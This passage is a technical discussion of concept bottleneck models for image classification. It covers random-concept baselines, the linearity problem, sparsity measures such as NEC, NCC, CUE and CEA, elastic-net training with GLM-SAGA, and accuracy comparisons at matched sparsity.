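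There is good but indirect evidence that this happens in practice. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) made random concepts by joining one to five words from a list of about 500,000 and encoding the phrases with CLIP's text encoder. On CIFAR-10, with a backbone that outputs 512 numbers, 64 of these phrases, an eighth of the number the theorem requires, were enough for about 90 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for a linear probe. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a linear classifier depends on at most nine directions in $z$, and a dataset with more classes would need more.

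Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the reconstruction by freezing a random concept layer and training a linear decoder to recover the backbone's outputs from its scores. The decoder's error fell steadily as they added concepts, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and Elements. Theorem 4.1 predicts a fall for any outputs, so the evidence for a low-dimensional surface is how fast the error falls. A tester can also check for low dimensionality by counting how many of the largest eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix it takes to reach, say, 99 percent of the variance. If that count is well below $k$, a dense layer on random concepts will probably do nearly as well as the probe.

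Accuracy with random concepts depends on how many concepts each decision can use. Wang and Paschke build a classifier as a decision tree whose branching points each have their own small set of concepts, and they argue that each branching point needs on the order of $d$ random concepts. When they gave a tree with four branching points four times as many random concepts as a flat CBM, the two had similar accuracy. In the same experiment, though, the tree got close to its best accuracy with 64 concepts per branching point, which suggests that on the order of $d$ is more than each one needs.

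### The linearity problem

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern with a shorter argument in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Ignoring constants, LF-CBM computes its concept scores as $W_c z$ and its class scores as $W_F W_c z$, where $z$ is the backbone's output. The product $W_F W_c$ is a single matrix $W$, so the whole model is a linear classifier $Wz$. They conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant and call this the linearity problem.

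On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear CBMs classified more than 85 percent of images correctly with each of two absurd vocabularies. One consisted of random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and the other of words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

The algebra is correct, but "redundant" is too strong. Multiplying the two matrices always gives a linear classifier. However, a given linear classifier $W$ may not be such a product, because $W_c$ is fixed before the final layer trains and each row of $W$ must be a weighted sum of the rows of $W_c$. If $W_c$ has $d$ independent rows and the final layer is dense, any $W$ is possible, which is the exact-copy case of Theorem 4.1. With fewer independent rows or a sparse final layer, the choice of concepts limits the classifier. The random vocabulary contained 2,500 strings and the ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 outputs, so that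 experiment had enough concepts for a full copy.

Concept scores can be meaningful even when the concept layer and the final layer collapse to a single matrix. If a linear concept layer's scores measured bill length and wing colour perfectly, the two layers would still collapse, and the explanations would be true.

### Whether a non-linearity fixes it

Tapli and colleagues propose putting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, inside the concept layer, which becomes $A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bz)$ with two trained matrices $A$ and $B$. (Their abstract places the non-linear step between the concept scores and the classifier, but the method they describe applies it before the scores.) The two stages no longer multiply out to one matrix, and the vocabulary starts to matter. On ImageNet100, the non-linear model reached about 85 percent accuracy with relevant concepts and lost roughly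 25 points with random strings, while the linear model's accuracy hardly changed.

This is compatible with the reconstruction formula, in which $z$ can still be recovered after an invertible $\sigma$ is applied to the scores, because the two set-ups differ. In the formula, the non-linearity acts on each finished score, it is invertible, and the classifier on top is powerful enough to undo it. In the remedy, the non-linearity comes before the scores, it isn't invertible for a single number, and the final layer is linear. A linear layer can't exactly undo even an invertible non-linearity such as tanh. Tanh turns scores of 3 and 4 into 0.995 and 0.999, which leaves the linear layer only a tiny difference to use. For small scores, tanh is almost a straight line, so hardly anything changes. How much the non-linearity limits the classifier therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

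So both findings can be right. They conflict only over the stronger conclusion of Tapli and colleagues, that the non-linear step ensures that accuracy reflects the relevance of the concepts. A ReLU layer can still pass everything through. For any number $t$,

$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$$

so a layer with $2d$ hidden units can compute any linear map of $z$ exactly, a random one included. Nothing in the architecture rules out the copy. Whether training finds it depends on the labels and the optimiser, and the results with random strings varied a lot between runs, which suggests that training difficulty accounts for some of the 25 points.

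With meaningless strings, accuracy drops 25 points, from 85 to about 60 percent, on 100 classes where guessing would give 1 percent. The ReLU reduces the problem, but a tester still has to run the comparison with random words.

The other half of their method, distillation, works against the first half. To recover accuracy, Tapli and colleagues train the final layer to match the outputs of a linear probe on the same backbone. This raises the non-linear model from 82.3 to about 85.5 percent on ImageNet100, and the non-linear model in the random-string comparison already had this training. But matching the probe's outputs from the concept scores is the same task that Theorem 4.1 covers, although the theorem bounds a different measure of error. The concept layer doesn't change during distillation, so the extra three points can't come from better concepts. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled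 models need further checks for leakage.

Even rounding every score to yes or no, which discards the decimals that could carry extra information, has limited benefit when there are many concepts. If two backbone outputs form an angle $\theta$, a random row gives them scores of opposite sign with probability $\theta/\pi$. Counting disagreements over a few hundred random yes/no concepts is therefore enough to estimate the angle between the backbone outputs of any two images.

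### What follows for a trained concept layer

The concepts in a trained model may still be meaningful. A layer of excellent concept detectors can have $d$ independent rows, just like a random layer, and with a dense final layer both reach the probe's accuracy, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them in that case.

Training the decoder of Schmalwasser and colleagues on a finished model takes little compute and shows whether the concept vocabulary limits a dense final layer. The decoder is a linear regression from the model's concept scores back to $z$, evaluated by how much of the variance in $z$ it recovers on held-out images. If it recovers nearly all of the variance, the vocabulary places almost no limit on the final layer. If it recovers little, accuracy depends on which directions $W_c$ has kept.

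A concept layer can classify accurately using any directions that separate the classes, even if they don't match the concept names. For example, a layer of species detectors labeled with concept names, like the possible Bobolink detector in VLG-CBM, would easily beat a random layer, especially with a sparse final layer. So a trained layer that outperforms a random layer of equal size has learned something useful about the classes, but its concept names still need to be tested separately.

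Correct concept scores can also carry extra information. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept layer on Elements with true labels for the task images, and it made no concept errors. Yet one published measure of leakage was higher for this layer (0.56) than for the three they trained on images from other sources. The lowest value was 0.41, so choosing among the four by this measure would have selected a layer trained on abstract patterns, whose concept error on the real task was 0.49. A second leakage measure, based on mutual information, hardly differed between the layers.

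## Counting the concepts behind a decision

VLG-CBM's ImageNet model uses about 5 concepts per class or about 3,000 per image, depending on how one counts. Papers use at least half a dozen such counts, often under the name "sparsity", so a tester needs to know what each one includes and leaves out.

### Number of Effective Concepts

NEC, the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class, comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who define it as

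$$\mathrm{NEC}(W_F)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{(W_F)_{ji}\neq 0\}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented final layer with three classes and six concepts:

| | yellow belly | black wings | striped head | long tail | short bill | white rump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobolink | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
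| Crow | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goldfinch | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The rows have 3, 1 and 5 non-zero weights, so NEC is 9/3 = 3. In a fully dense layer, NEC equals the total number of concepts, which is 6 in this example and 10,000 for LaBo on birds. Srivastava and colleagues recommend an NEC of 5, because a user can easily look at five concepts.

NEC can be computed with one line of code and no images, but a weight is left out of the count only if it is exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent with a sparsity penalty tends to leave many weights at small values such as 0.0001, so NEC comes out as if the layer were dense.

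NEC also counts every non-zero weight equally, so the goldfinch's weight of 0.01 for "short bill" counts as much as its 2.2 for "yellow belly". NEC doesn't depend on the concept scores either. If a goldfinch photo has an exactly average score for "black wings", that concept contributes nothing to the decision, but NEC still counts it.

The average can hide large differences between classes. In the invented layer, the crow depends on one concept and the goldfinch on five. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the real distribution for VLG-CBM on CUB and Places365 at NEC 5, and found that most classes use close to five concepts and a few use well over five. The Bobolink's explanation lists five concepts and leaves 0.03 for the others, so its row must have at least six non-zero weights.

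A less obvious problem is that limiting NEC also limits the vocabulary, because a final layer with $C$ classes can use at most $\mathrm{NEC}\times C$ different concepts. De Santis and colleagues point out that at NEC 5, a three-class model can use at most 15 concepts, and a two-class model with a single output at most 5. With 200 bird species, the cap is 1,000, which is too high to matter much.

### Number of Contributing Concepts

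De Santis and colleagues proposed the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC) to keep explanations short without that cap. For one image and one class, take the absolute value of every concept's contribution, sort from largest to smallest, and add them up until the sum reaches a set share $\tau$ of the total. The number of concepts this takes is the count for that decision. NCC is the average over all $N$ images and all $C$ classes:

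$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\min\Big\{q:\ \sum_{s=1}^{q}u^{(n)}_{(s),j}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{i=1}^{k}u^{(n)}_{i,j}\Big\}$$

Here $u^{(n)}_{i,j}$ is the absolute contribution of concept $i$ to class $j$ on image $n$, and $u^{(n)}_{(s),j}$ is the $s$-th largest of them. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 95 percent.

The first of two invented decisions is concentrated, with contributions of 4.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. They total 8.0, so the 95% target is 7.6. The largest three add up to 7.5 and the fourth brings the sum to 7.8, so the count is 4.

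The scattered decision has five contributions of 0.5 and 195 of 0.1, which total 22.0, and the target is 20.9. The five larger contributions add up to 2.5, and reaching the target requires 184 of the smaller ones, so the count is 189. Because the sum equals the target exactly, rounding errors in code may give 190. A top-five list would cover all of the concentrated decision and 11 percent of the scattered one.

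For the Bobolink photo the count is 3, since its three largest contributions make up 6.51 of 6.62.

NCC is never larger than NEC for the same model, because a concept with a zero weight contributes nothing. De Santis and colleagues prove that the two are equal at $\tau = 100$ percent if no concept with a non-zero weight ever scores exactly zero. Standardised scores are almost never exactly zero, but the equality fails for models that deliberately set most scores to zero.

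### What moves NCC

The coverage level matters most when the contributions are many and small.

| Coverage $\tau$ | Concentrated decision | Scattered decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 156 |
| 90% | 3 | 178 |
| 95% | 4 | 189 |
| 99% | 5 | 198 |
| 100% | 5 | 200 |

The 95 percent threshold is arbitrary, and the concepts left out can still affect which class the model predicts. In the five-concept LM4CV model's blue bird example, the absolute contributions total 809.96, and four concepts are enough to cover 95 percent of that. The fifth contributes −36.48. If the runner-up class's score is within 36.48 of the top score, the concept that NCC leaves out could decide which species the model predicts.

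One way to avoid a cut-off is the Hoyer index, which *SCoCCA* (2026), a method for splitting CLIP's image vectors into concepts, applies to its concept coefficients. For a list $u$ of $k$ numbers it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}-\lVert u\rVert_1/\lVert u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{k}-1}$$

where $\lVert u\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert u\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 when all the numbers are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. Applied to contributions in a 200-concept model, it gives 0.95 for the concentrated decision and 0.14 for the scattered one. But if the concentrated decision came from a model with only five concepts, the same five contributions would give 0.47. The index depends on how many zeros surround the numbers, and a reader can't translate 0.95 into a number of concepts to look at. *SCoCCA* also reports the share of the total that the ten largest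 coefficients supply, which is easier to read but fixes the cut-off at ten.

NCC, like the top-five share, depends on the zero point of the scores. Suppose three concepts each have a weight of 10 and a photo scores 0.27, 0.25 and 0.26 on them. The raw contributions are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.6, and it takes all three to reach 95 percent of the total. If the training averages are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.26, subtracting them leaves contributions of 0.7, 0 and 0. The count drops to 1, though every prediction stays the same. De Santis and colleagues avoid the problem by standardising every score first. Standardising also divides each score by its standard deviation, but this doesn't change the contributions because the weight grows by the same factor.

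NCC averages over every class, so on CUB 199 of every 200 terms concern species that the model did not choose. If the predicted species needs 12 concepts and every other species needs 4, NCC is 4.04, but the person reading the explanation has to read 12 concepts. De Santis and colleagues mention that NCC can be computed for the predicted class alone, and Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) had already used that version in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. The all-class average is still relevant because the other classes' scores also determine which class the model predicts, but it does not describe the explanation a user sees.

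Averaging over images has the same weakness as averaging over classes. The concentrated and scattered decisions average 96.5 concepts, which describes neither well. Schrodi and colleagues report a mean of 8.8 concepts for the predicted class, with a standard deviation of 8.1, for one of their models on ImageNet. A median and a 90th percentile would be more informative than the mean.

### How far NEC and NCC diverge in practice

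De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM's final layer to each target on three datasets. ISIC2018 contains photos of skin lesions in seven classes.

| | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Concepts available | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Most that NEC 5 allows | 1,000 | 35 | 5,000 |
| Concepts used at NEC 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Concepts used at NCC 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
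| Accuracy at NEC 5 | 72.54% | 69.38% | 71.23% |
| Accuracy at NCC 5 | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

On CUB and ImageNet, choosing NCC 5 over NEC 5 makes little difference. The final layer uses 7 to 10 percent more concepts and gains about one point of accuracy. On ISIC2018, it uses 62 percent more concepts and gains over three points. It uses 47 concepts there, more than NEC 5 allows. So the argument about the cap is right, but the cap matters mainly for datasets with few classes, such as many medical ones.

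Some of the extra accuracy comes from NCC 5 being a looser limit. A model with an NCC of 5 has an NEC of at least 5 and usually more, so accuracy at NCC 5 is not comparable with accuracy at NEC 5. On CUB, LF-CBM reached 53.5 percent accuracy at NEC 5 in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments and 58.1 percent at NCC 5 in De Santis and colleagues' experiments, although differences in training may explain part of that gap.

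### Concepts that can affect any class

NEC and NCC count concepts class by class. Schrodi and colleagues count them for the whole model instead. For an image with scores $g_i(z)$, a concept is active if its score is non-zero and at least one class has a non-zero weight on it:

$$A(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{g_i(z)\neq 0 \ \text{ and } \ (W_F)_{ji}\neq 0 \text{ for some class } j\}$$

UCBM, the paper's own model, finds its concepts by factorising the backbone's outputs. For each image, it keeps only the highest-scoring concepts and sets the other scores to zero. The table shows the average number of active concepts per image, with VLG-CBM evaluated at NEC 5.

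| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 4,238 of 4,521 | 212 of 212 | 1,820 of 2,008 |
| VLG-CBM | 3,019 of 4,300 | 662 of 671 | 1,383 of 2,186 |
| UCBM | 42 of 3,000 | 64 of 200 | 162 of 1,825 |

VLG-CBM reaches 3,019 concepts with five weights per class because different classes use different concepts, so a thousand classes can cover up to 5,000. Its concept scores are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept with a weight for any class counts as active on every photo. Schrodi and colleagues object that a concept can then affect the result by raising or lowering another class's score, even if the concept isn't visible in the image.

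Most of those 3,019 concepts belong to classes that score far below the predicted class. The number of active concepts is therefore a poor guide to the explanation a user reads, as Schrodi and colleagues' own figures show. On ImageNet, switching off UCBM's selection step raises the number of active concepts from 42 to 3,000, but the number needed to account for 95 percent of the predicted class's score rises only from 5.0 to 8.8. On CUB, the number needed rises from 5.3 to 5.8.

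Cutting a model's concept scores lowers its accuracy if it wasn't trained to work with only a few. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which proposes a model whose concept scores are mostly zero, kept only the highest scores per image in LF-CBM as a comparison. CIFAR-100 accuracy at a budget of five concepts fell from 39.7 to 25.0 percent. This cut was crude, though, because a high-scoring concept may have zero weight for every plausible class, while one with a middling score may matter a lot.

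### Counting the vocabulary

The simplest measure is the total number of concepts, $k$. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for selecting a small set of concepts, uses it as the main measure of compactness and reports accuracy at a range of set sizes. $k$ is a good measure of the work of building or auditing a model, since someone has to name, label and check each concept. Labelling M-CBM's concepts with GPT-4.1 cost about 14 cents each, or roughly $370 for ImageNet. But a dense and a sparse model with the same vocabulary have the same $k$, because it doesn't depend on the final layer.

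Some papers report the share of final-layer weights that are non-zero, which is NEC divided by $k$. Srivastava and colleagues give 0.2 percent for VLG-CBM, which is about five weights out of the roughly 2,200 concepts on Places365. The share is useful for judging how strongly the penalty acted, but it is a poor measure of the length of an explanation. LF-CBM has around 30 non-zero weights per class on each dataset, which is 23 percent of its 128 concepts on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 percent of its 4,505 on ImageNet. Adding a thousand useless concepts with zero weights would lower either percentage without shortening the explanations.

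Two other measures combine accuracy and vocabulary size in one number. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose concept utilisation efficiency (CUE):

$$\mathrm{CUE}=\frac{10000\times \mathrm{Acc}}{k\times \bar L}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy as a fraction and $\bar L$ is the average number of letters in a concept's name. The purpose is to favour short, simple concepts over long descriptions. Their model, Res-CBM, starts from a small set of common words and adds concepts to fill the gaps. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where PCBM is the plain post-hoc CBM with concepts from ConceptNet:

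| Model | Accuracy | Concepts | Letters per name | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 80.4% | 175 | 9 | 5.11 |
| Res-CBM | 88.0% | 247 | 7 | 5.09 |
| LF-CBM | 86.8% | 143 | 12 | 5.06 |
| LaBo | 84.9% | 100 | 27 | 3.14 |

PCBM has the best CUE and the worst accuracy. Doubling the vocabulary halves CUE, and no realistic gain in accuracy can make up for that. CUE also rises when concept names get shorter, so changing "yellow belly" to "belly" or translating the names into a language with shorter words would improve the score without changing any predictions.

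Shang and colleagues also argue that a reasonable number of concepts lies between $\log_2 C$ and $d$. With $d$ concepts, the scores can reproduce the whole backbone output. The lower limit comes from counting combinations of yes/no concepts. Eight such concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own. However, that is only the minimum for a code, and eight visible features of birds may not separate the species that neatly.

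Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise CUE because it has no upper limit and depends on how the names are written. Their alternative is concept-efficient accuracy (CEA):

$$\mathrm{CEA}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}}{(\log_b k)^{\beta}},\qquad b=\lceil \log_2 C\rceil,\quad \beta=0.25$$

The base $b$ is the minimum number of yes/no concepts needed to tell the classes apart, so a perfect classifier with only $b$ concepts would score 1. For LaBo on CUB, $b$ is 8 and $\log_8 10{,}000$ is 4.43. The fourth root of 4.43 is 1.45, and dividing LaBo's 66.8 percent accuracy by 1.45 gives a CEA of 46.1 percent.

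CEA penalizes additional concepts far less than CUE does. On CUB, going from 500 concepts to 1,000 lowers CEA by about 1.4 points for a model with 70 percent accuracy, which the model could offset by classifying another 2 percent of the photos correctly. The value of $\beta$, which Zhao and colleagues chose, determines how much extra accuracy offsets additional concepts. The formula is also undefined for two classes, because $b$ is then 1 and a logarithm can't have base 1.

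The bigger limitation is that CEA, like CUE, ignores how many concepts each decision uses. Averaged over 11 datasets, LM4CV scores 56.4 percent with 873 concepts and VLG-CBM scores 57.0 percent with 732, even though LM4CV's dense layer uses all of its concepts for every class and VLG-CBM's sparse layer uses only a few. Measuring NEC only requires counting the weights of a finished model. Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes to training, but that applies only to setting it to a target.

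### A short explanation can still be wrong

Of these counts, only CUE uses the concept names, and it uses only their length. Shuffling the names would make the explanations false without changing any of the counts or the model's accuracy.

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) built pairs of models on CUB that use the 312 human-labelled attributes as concepts and switch most of them off for each photo. One pair gives a clean comparison because both models share the same CLIP image network and selection method. One model takes its concept scores from CLIP's image-text similarities, as many label-free models do, and the other from a predictor trained on the human labels.

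| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Concepts switched off | Left on, per photo | Left on and really present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarities | 69.7% | 95.5% | about 14 | 19.6% |
| Predictor trained on labels | 69.6% | 96.2% | about 12 | 52.7% |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy and sparsity, but according to the annotators, four out of five concepts in the CLIP model's explanations are not in the photo. Two example photos have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking concepts at random would be right about 9 percent of the time. Stronger sparsity didn't help much: another CLIP version switched off 98 percent of the concepts, leaving about six per photo, and only 18 percent of those were present.

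Panousis and Marcos combine the three quantities into a score called Clarity, the harmonic mean of accuracy, the share of concepts switched off, and the share of the remaining concepts that are present. It is 0.40 for the CLIP model in the table and 0.69 for the other. They also asked 50 people to judge from the listed concepts whether a model had classified each photo correctly. Once they controlled for Clarity, sparsity had no detectable effect on people's trust. The analysis compares average trust per model, so it rests on few data points. Clarity also needs human concept labels, which most label-free models lack.

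A very low count can be a warning sign. Schrodi and colleagues found that UCBM typically needs only one concept to recognise a goldfish, an abacus or a crossword, but around 13 for a golden retriever or a monastery. A concept that can pick out goldfish among a thousand classes on its own may do little more than detect goldfish. Models whose concept names are random words can also keep much of their accuracy at a low NEC or NCC.

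### Which count to use

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many concepts does a user have to read to follow one prediction? | NCC for the predicted class, with standardised scores, and the median and 90th percentile over images |
| How long is the model's rule for a class? | The number of non-zero weights for that class, with NEC as the average |
| How easily could the final layer copy a linear probe? | NEC, together with $k$ and $d$ |
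| How many concept scores could affect this prediction at all? | Active concepts per image |
| How much work is it to label and check the model? | The number of concepts with a non-zero weight for any class |
| Is a larger vocabulary worth it? | Accuracy plotted against $k$, which needs no exchange rate between the two |

NEC suits the question about copying the probe because it limits how many rows of $W_c$ each class can combine. NCC sets no such limit, so a class can have hundreds of non-zero weights and still have a low NCC if a few concepts dominate on each photo.

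The value of the count matters as much as which count a paper reports. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at an NEC of about 30, which is a fair way to hold sparsity equal but gives users six times as many concepts per class as Srivastava and colleagues recommend. NCC is worth reporting alongside NEC for datasets with fewer than about ten classes, because the cap on the vocabulary starts to matter at that size.

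## Comparing models at equal sparsity

LF-CBM correctly classifies about 74 percent of CUB's test photos at the sparsity its designers chose, but only about 54 percent at NEC 5. Another model that reports 65 percent could therefore be better or worse than LF-CBM, depending on how many concepts that model uses. The usual remedy is to give every model the same kind of final layer, set each one to the same NEC or NCC, and compare accuracy.

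Srivastava and colleagues set out the procedure for NEC, and De Santis and colleagues adapted it to NCC:

1. Freeze the concept layer and compute the concept scores of every training image.
2. Standardise each concept's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images.
3. Train the final layer repeatedly with a sparsity penalty, starting with one so strong that every weight is zero and weakening it step by step.
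4. Take the version whose NEC or NCC is nearest the target.
5. For NEC, delete the smallest weights until the average is exactly on target.
6. Measure accuracy on images that played no part in the earlier steps.

Freezing matters because training on class labels would otherwise pull the concept scores toward whatever separates the classes. *Take 5* (2023), a method for ordinary image classifiers, fits a sparse layer to a selected set of features and then fine-tunes the features to suit that layer. This is harmless when the features have no names, but in a CBM it would change the concept scores being evaluated.

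Standardising the concept scores matters because the penalty depends on the size of each weight. If one concept's scores vary by about 0.01 between photos and another's by about 1, the first needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect. The penalty would then remove the first concept before the second, even if both were equally informative.

### The elastic net and its solver

The penalty in step 3 is the elastic net. The final layer minimises

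$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}\big(W_F\,g(z_n)+b_F,\;y_n\big)+\lambda\Big[\alpha\lVert W_F\rVert_1+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, $y_n$ is the true class of image $n$, $\lVert W_F\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and $\lVert W_F\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets the mix.

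The absolute-value part of the penalty produces the zeros. It grows at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, so a concept gets a non-zero weight only if it reduces the classification loss by more than $\alpha\lambda$ per unit of weight. The squared part grows very slowly near zero, so on its own it would leave nearly every concept with a non-zero weight.

The squared part of the penalty spreads weight across near-duplicate concepts. If "yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" have almost the same scores, the absolute-value part is the same however the weight is split between them, while the squared part is smallest when the split is even. Near-duplicates therefore tend to enter the model together, and in a model limited to five concepts per class they take up two places. De Santis and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which keeps this effect small. The PyPI page for the solver, *glm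 saga*, lists 0.8 and 0.99 as typical values.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, introduced that solver, GLM-SAGA, which LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM all use. Ordinary gradient descent estimates each update from a small batch of images, and the noise keeps small weights hovering around zero. GLM-SAGA stores the latest gradient information for every training image and uses it to cancel most of the noise. After each update with step size $\gamma$, it also shrinks every weight:

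$$w \leftarrow \frac{\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\gamma\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\gamma\lambda\alpha$ is 0.01, a weight of 2.10 shrinks to about 2.09, while a weight of 0.004 becomes exactly zero and so does not count toward NEC.

The series of solutions from strong to weak penalties is called the regularisation path. It starts at the smallest penalty that leaves every weight at zero:

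$$\lambda_{\max}=\max_{i,j}\;\frac{1}{\alpha N}\Big|\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i(z_n)\,(y_{nj}-\bar y_j)\Big|$$

Here $y_{nj}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\bar y_j$ is its average. The sum measures how strongly concept $i$ is associated with class $j$, so the concept most strongly associated with any single class enters first. Starting each solve from the previous solution saves time. Wong and colleagues computed 100 solutions on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 features in 33 minutes, while a standard solver took nearly 13 hours. The whole path for ImageNet took about six hours.

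### Landing on the target

Srivastava and colleagues train a layer at each of 50 penalties, spaced evenly on a log scale from $\lambda_{\max}$ down to $\lambda_{\max}/500$. Neighbouring penalties differ by about 13 percent, so none of the 50 layers is likely to have an NEC of exactly 5. They prune the layer whose NEC is closest to 5. Pruning can only lower NEC, so a tester should start from the layer with the nearest NEC above the target.

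Pruning works less well for NCC, because the smallest weights usually fall outside the 95 percent of contributions that NCC counts. The tester instead adjusts $\lambda$ until the average count reaches the target. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids pruning for NEC-style budgets by interpolating linearly between measured points on the regularization path, using extra values of $\lambda$ where the number of active concepts changes quickly. This is convenient for plotting a curve, but the accuracy it gives for a budget of five is an interpolated value, not the accuracy of a trained model.

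ANEC-5 is test accuracy with the final layer at NEC 5. ANEC-avg is the mean accuracy over six levels:

$$\text{ANEC-avg}=\frac{1}{6}\big(A_5+A_{10}+A_{15}+A_{20}+A_{25}+A_{30}\big)$$

where $A_m$ is accuracy at NEC $m$. De Santis and colleagues report the same two summaries for NCC.

### Results at matched sparsity

Srivastava and colleagues ran four trained models on CLIP's ResNet-50 image network. Each cell gives ANEC-5, then ANEC-avg, in percent.

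| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 / 88.63 | 65.73 / 66.48 | 59.74 / 62.70 | 60.38 / 66.03 |
| LF-CBM | 84.05 / 85.43 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 31.35 / 52.70 |
| LaBo | 78.69 / 82.05 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 24.27 / 45.53 | 41.97 / 59.27 |
| LM4CV | 53.72 / 69.02 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 3.77 / 26.65 | 3.63 / 15.25 |

VLG-CBM is the most accurate model on every dataset. LF-CBM comes second except on the CUB bird dataset, where LaBo beats it by more than ten points at NEC 5. Allowing more concepts hardly improves VLG-CBM on CIFAR-10 but greatly improves LF-CBM on CUB.

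De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with its rivals at NCC 5. The changed VLG-CBM is the version without class-restricted labels.

| Model | Backbone | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | ResNet | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | ResNet | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, changed | ResNet | 69.12% | 64.55% | not run |
| LF-CBM | ResNet | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
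| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| DN-CBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

The VLG-CBM cell for ImageNet is empty because labelling would have taken about 300 GPU-days. DN-CBM runs only on CLIP, while the other models use a ResNet-18 trained on birds for CUB and, for each of the other two datasets, a ResNet-50 trained on that dataset. Some of DN-CBM's deficit therefore probably comes from its backbone.

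### The level can change the ranking

ANEC-avg includes the accuracy at NEC 5, so a model that does very well there can lead on both summaries and still lose at every other level. Anyone with the two published numbers can separate them, because the mean over the other five levels is $(6\times\text{ANEC-avg}-\text{ANEC-5})/5$. The same formula works for NCC. Here it is for ImageNet:

| Measure and model | At 5 | Mean over 10 to 30 |
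|---|---|---|
| NEC: VLG-CBM | 59.74% | 63.29% |
| NEC: LF-CBM | 52.88% | 64.11% |
| NCC: M-CBM | 72.18% | 73.93% |
| NCC: LF-CBM | 62.20% | 70.46% |
| NCC: DN-CBM, ViT-B/16 | 60.23% | 71.93% |

VLG-CBM beats LF-CBM by seven points at NEC 5 but trails it slightly in average accuracy from NEC 10 to 30. This reversal needs checking, because LF-CBM's ANEC-avg is 62.24 percent on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and one of these figures may be a copying error. DN-CBM overtakes LF-CBM between the same two measures. M-CBM stays ahead of LF-CBM, but its lead shrinks from ten points to three and a half.

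Papers that compare models near NEC 30 therefore tend to find small differences. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* presents FCBM, which generates its final-layer weights from the concepts' text vectors, and compares it with LF-CBM and others at an NEC of "approximately 30", though the actual values range from 23 to 34. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, FCBM gets 66.34 percent accuracy at NEC 29.6 and LF-CBM gets 66.03 percent at NEC 26.0. FCBM's accuracy varies by 0.34 points between seeds, and it uses three or four more concepts per class, so at best it ties with LF-CBM.

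Another approach is to fix the accuracy and count the concepts. *AnyBottle* reports how many concepts a model needs to reach 90, 95 and 98 percent of its own accuracy with the full set. On three of its datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90 percent. Because the target is relative to each model's own best accuracy, a weak model could reach it with few concepts. Setting the target as a share of the linear probe's accuracy would avoid that. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer within 5 percent of the best validation accuracy, which suits someone building a single model but leaves competing models at different sparsities.

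A plot of accuracy against NEC from 5 to 30 makes the choice of level visible.

### What to hold fixed

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how much the backbone matters. Tapli and colleagues call their framework CBM-Suite, and they tested it on ImageNet100 with four backbones and four vision-language models as the source of concept labels:

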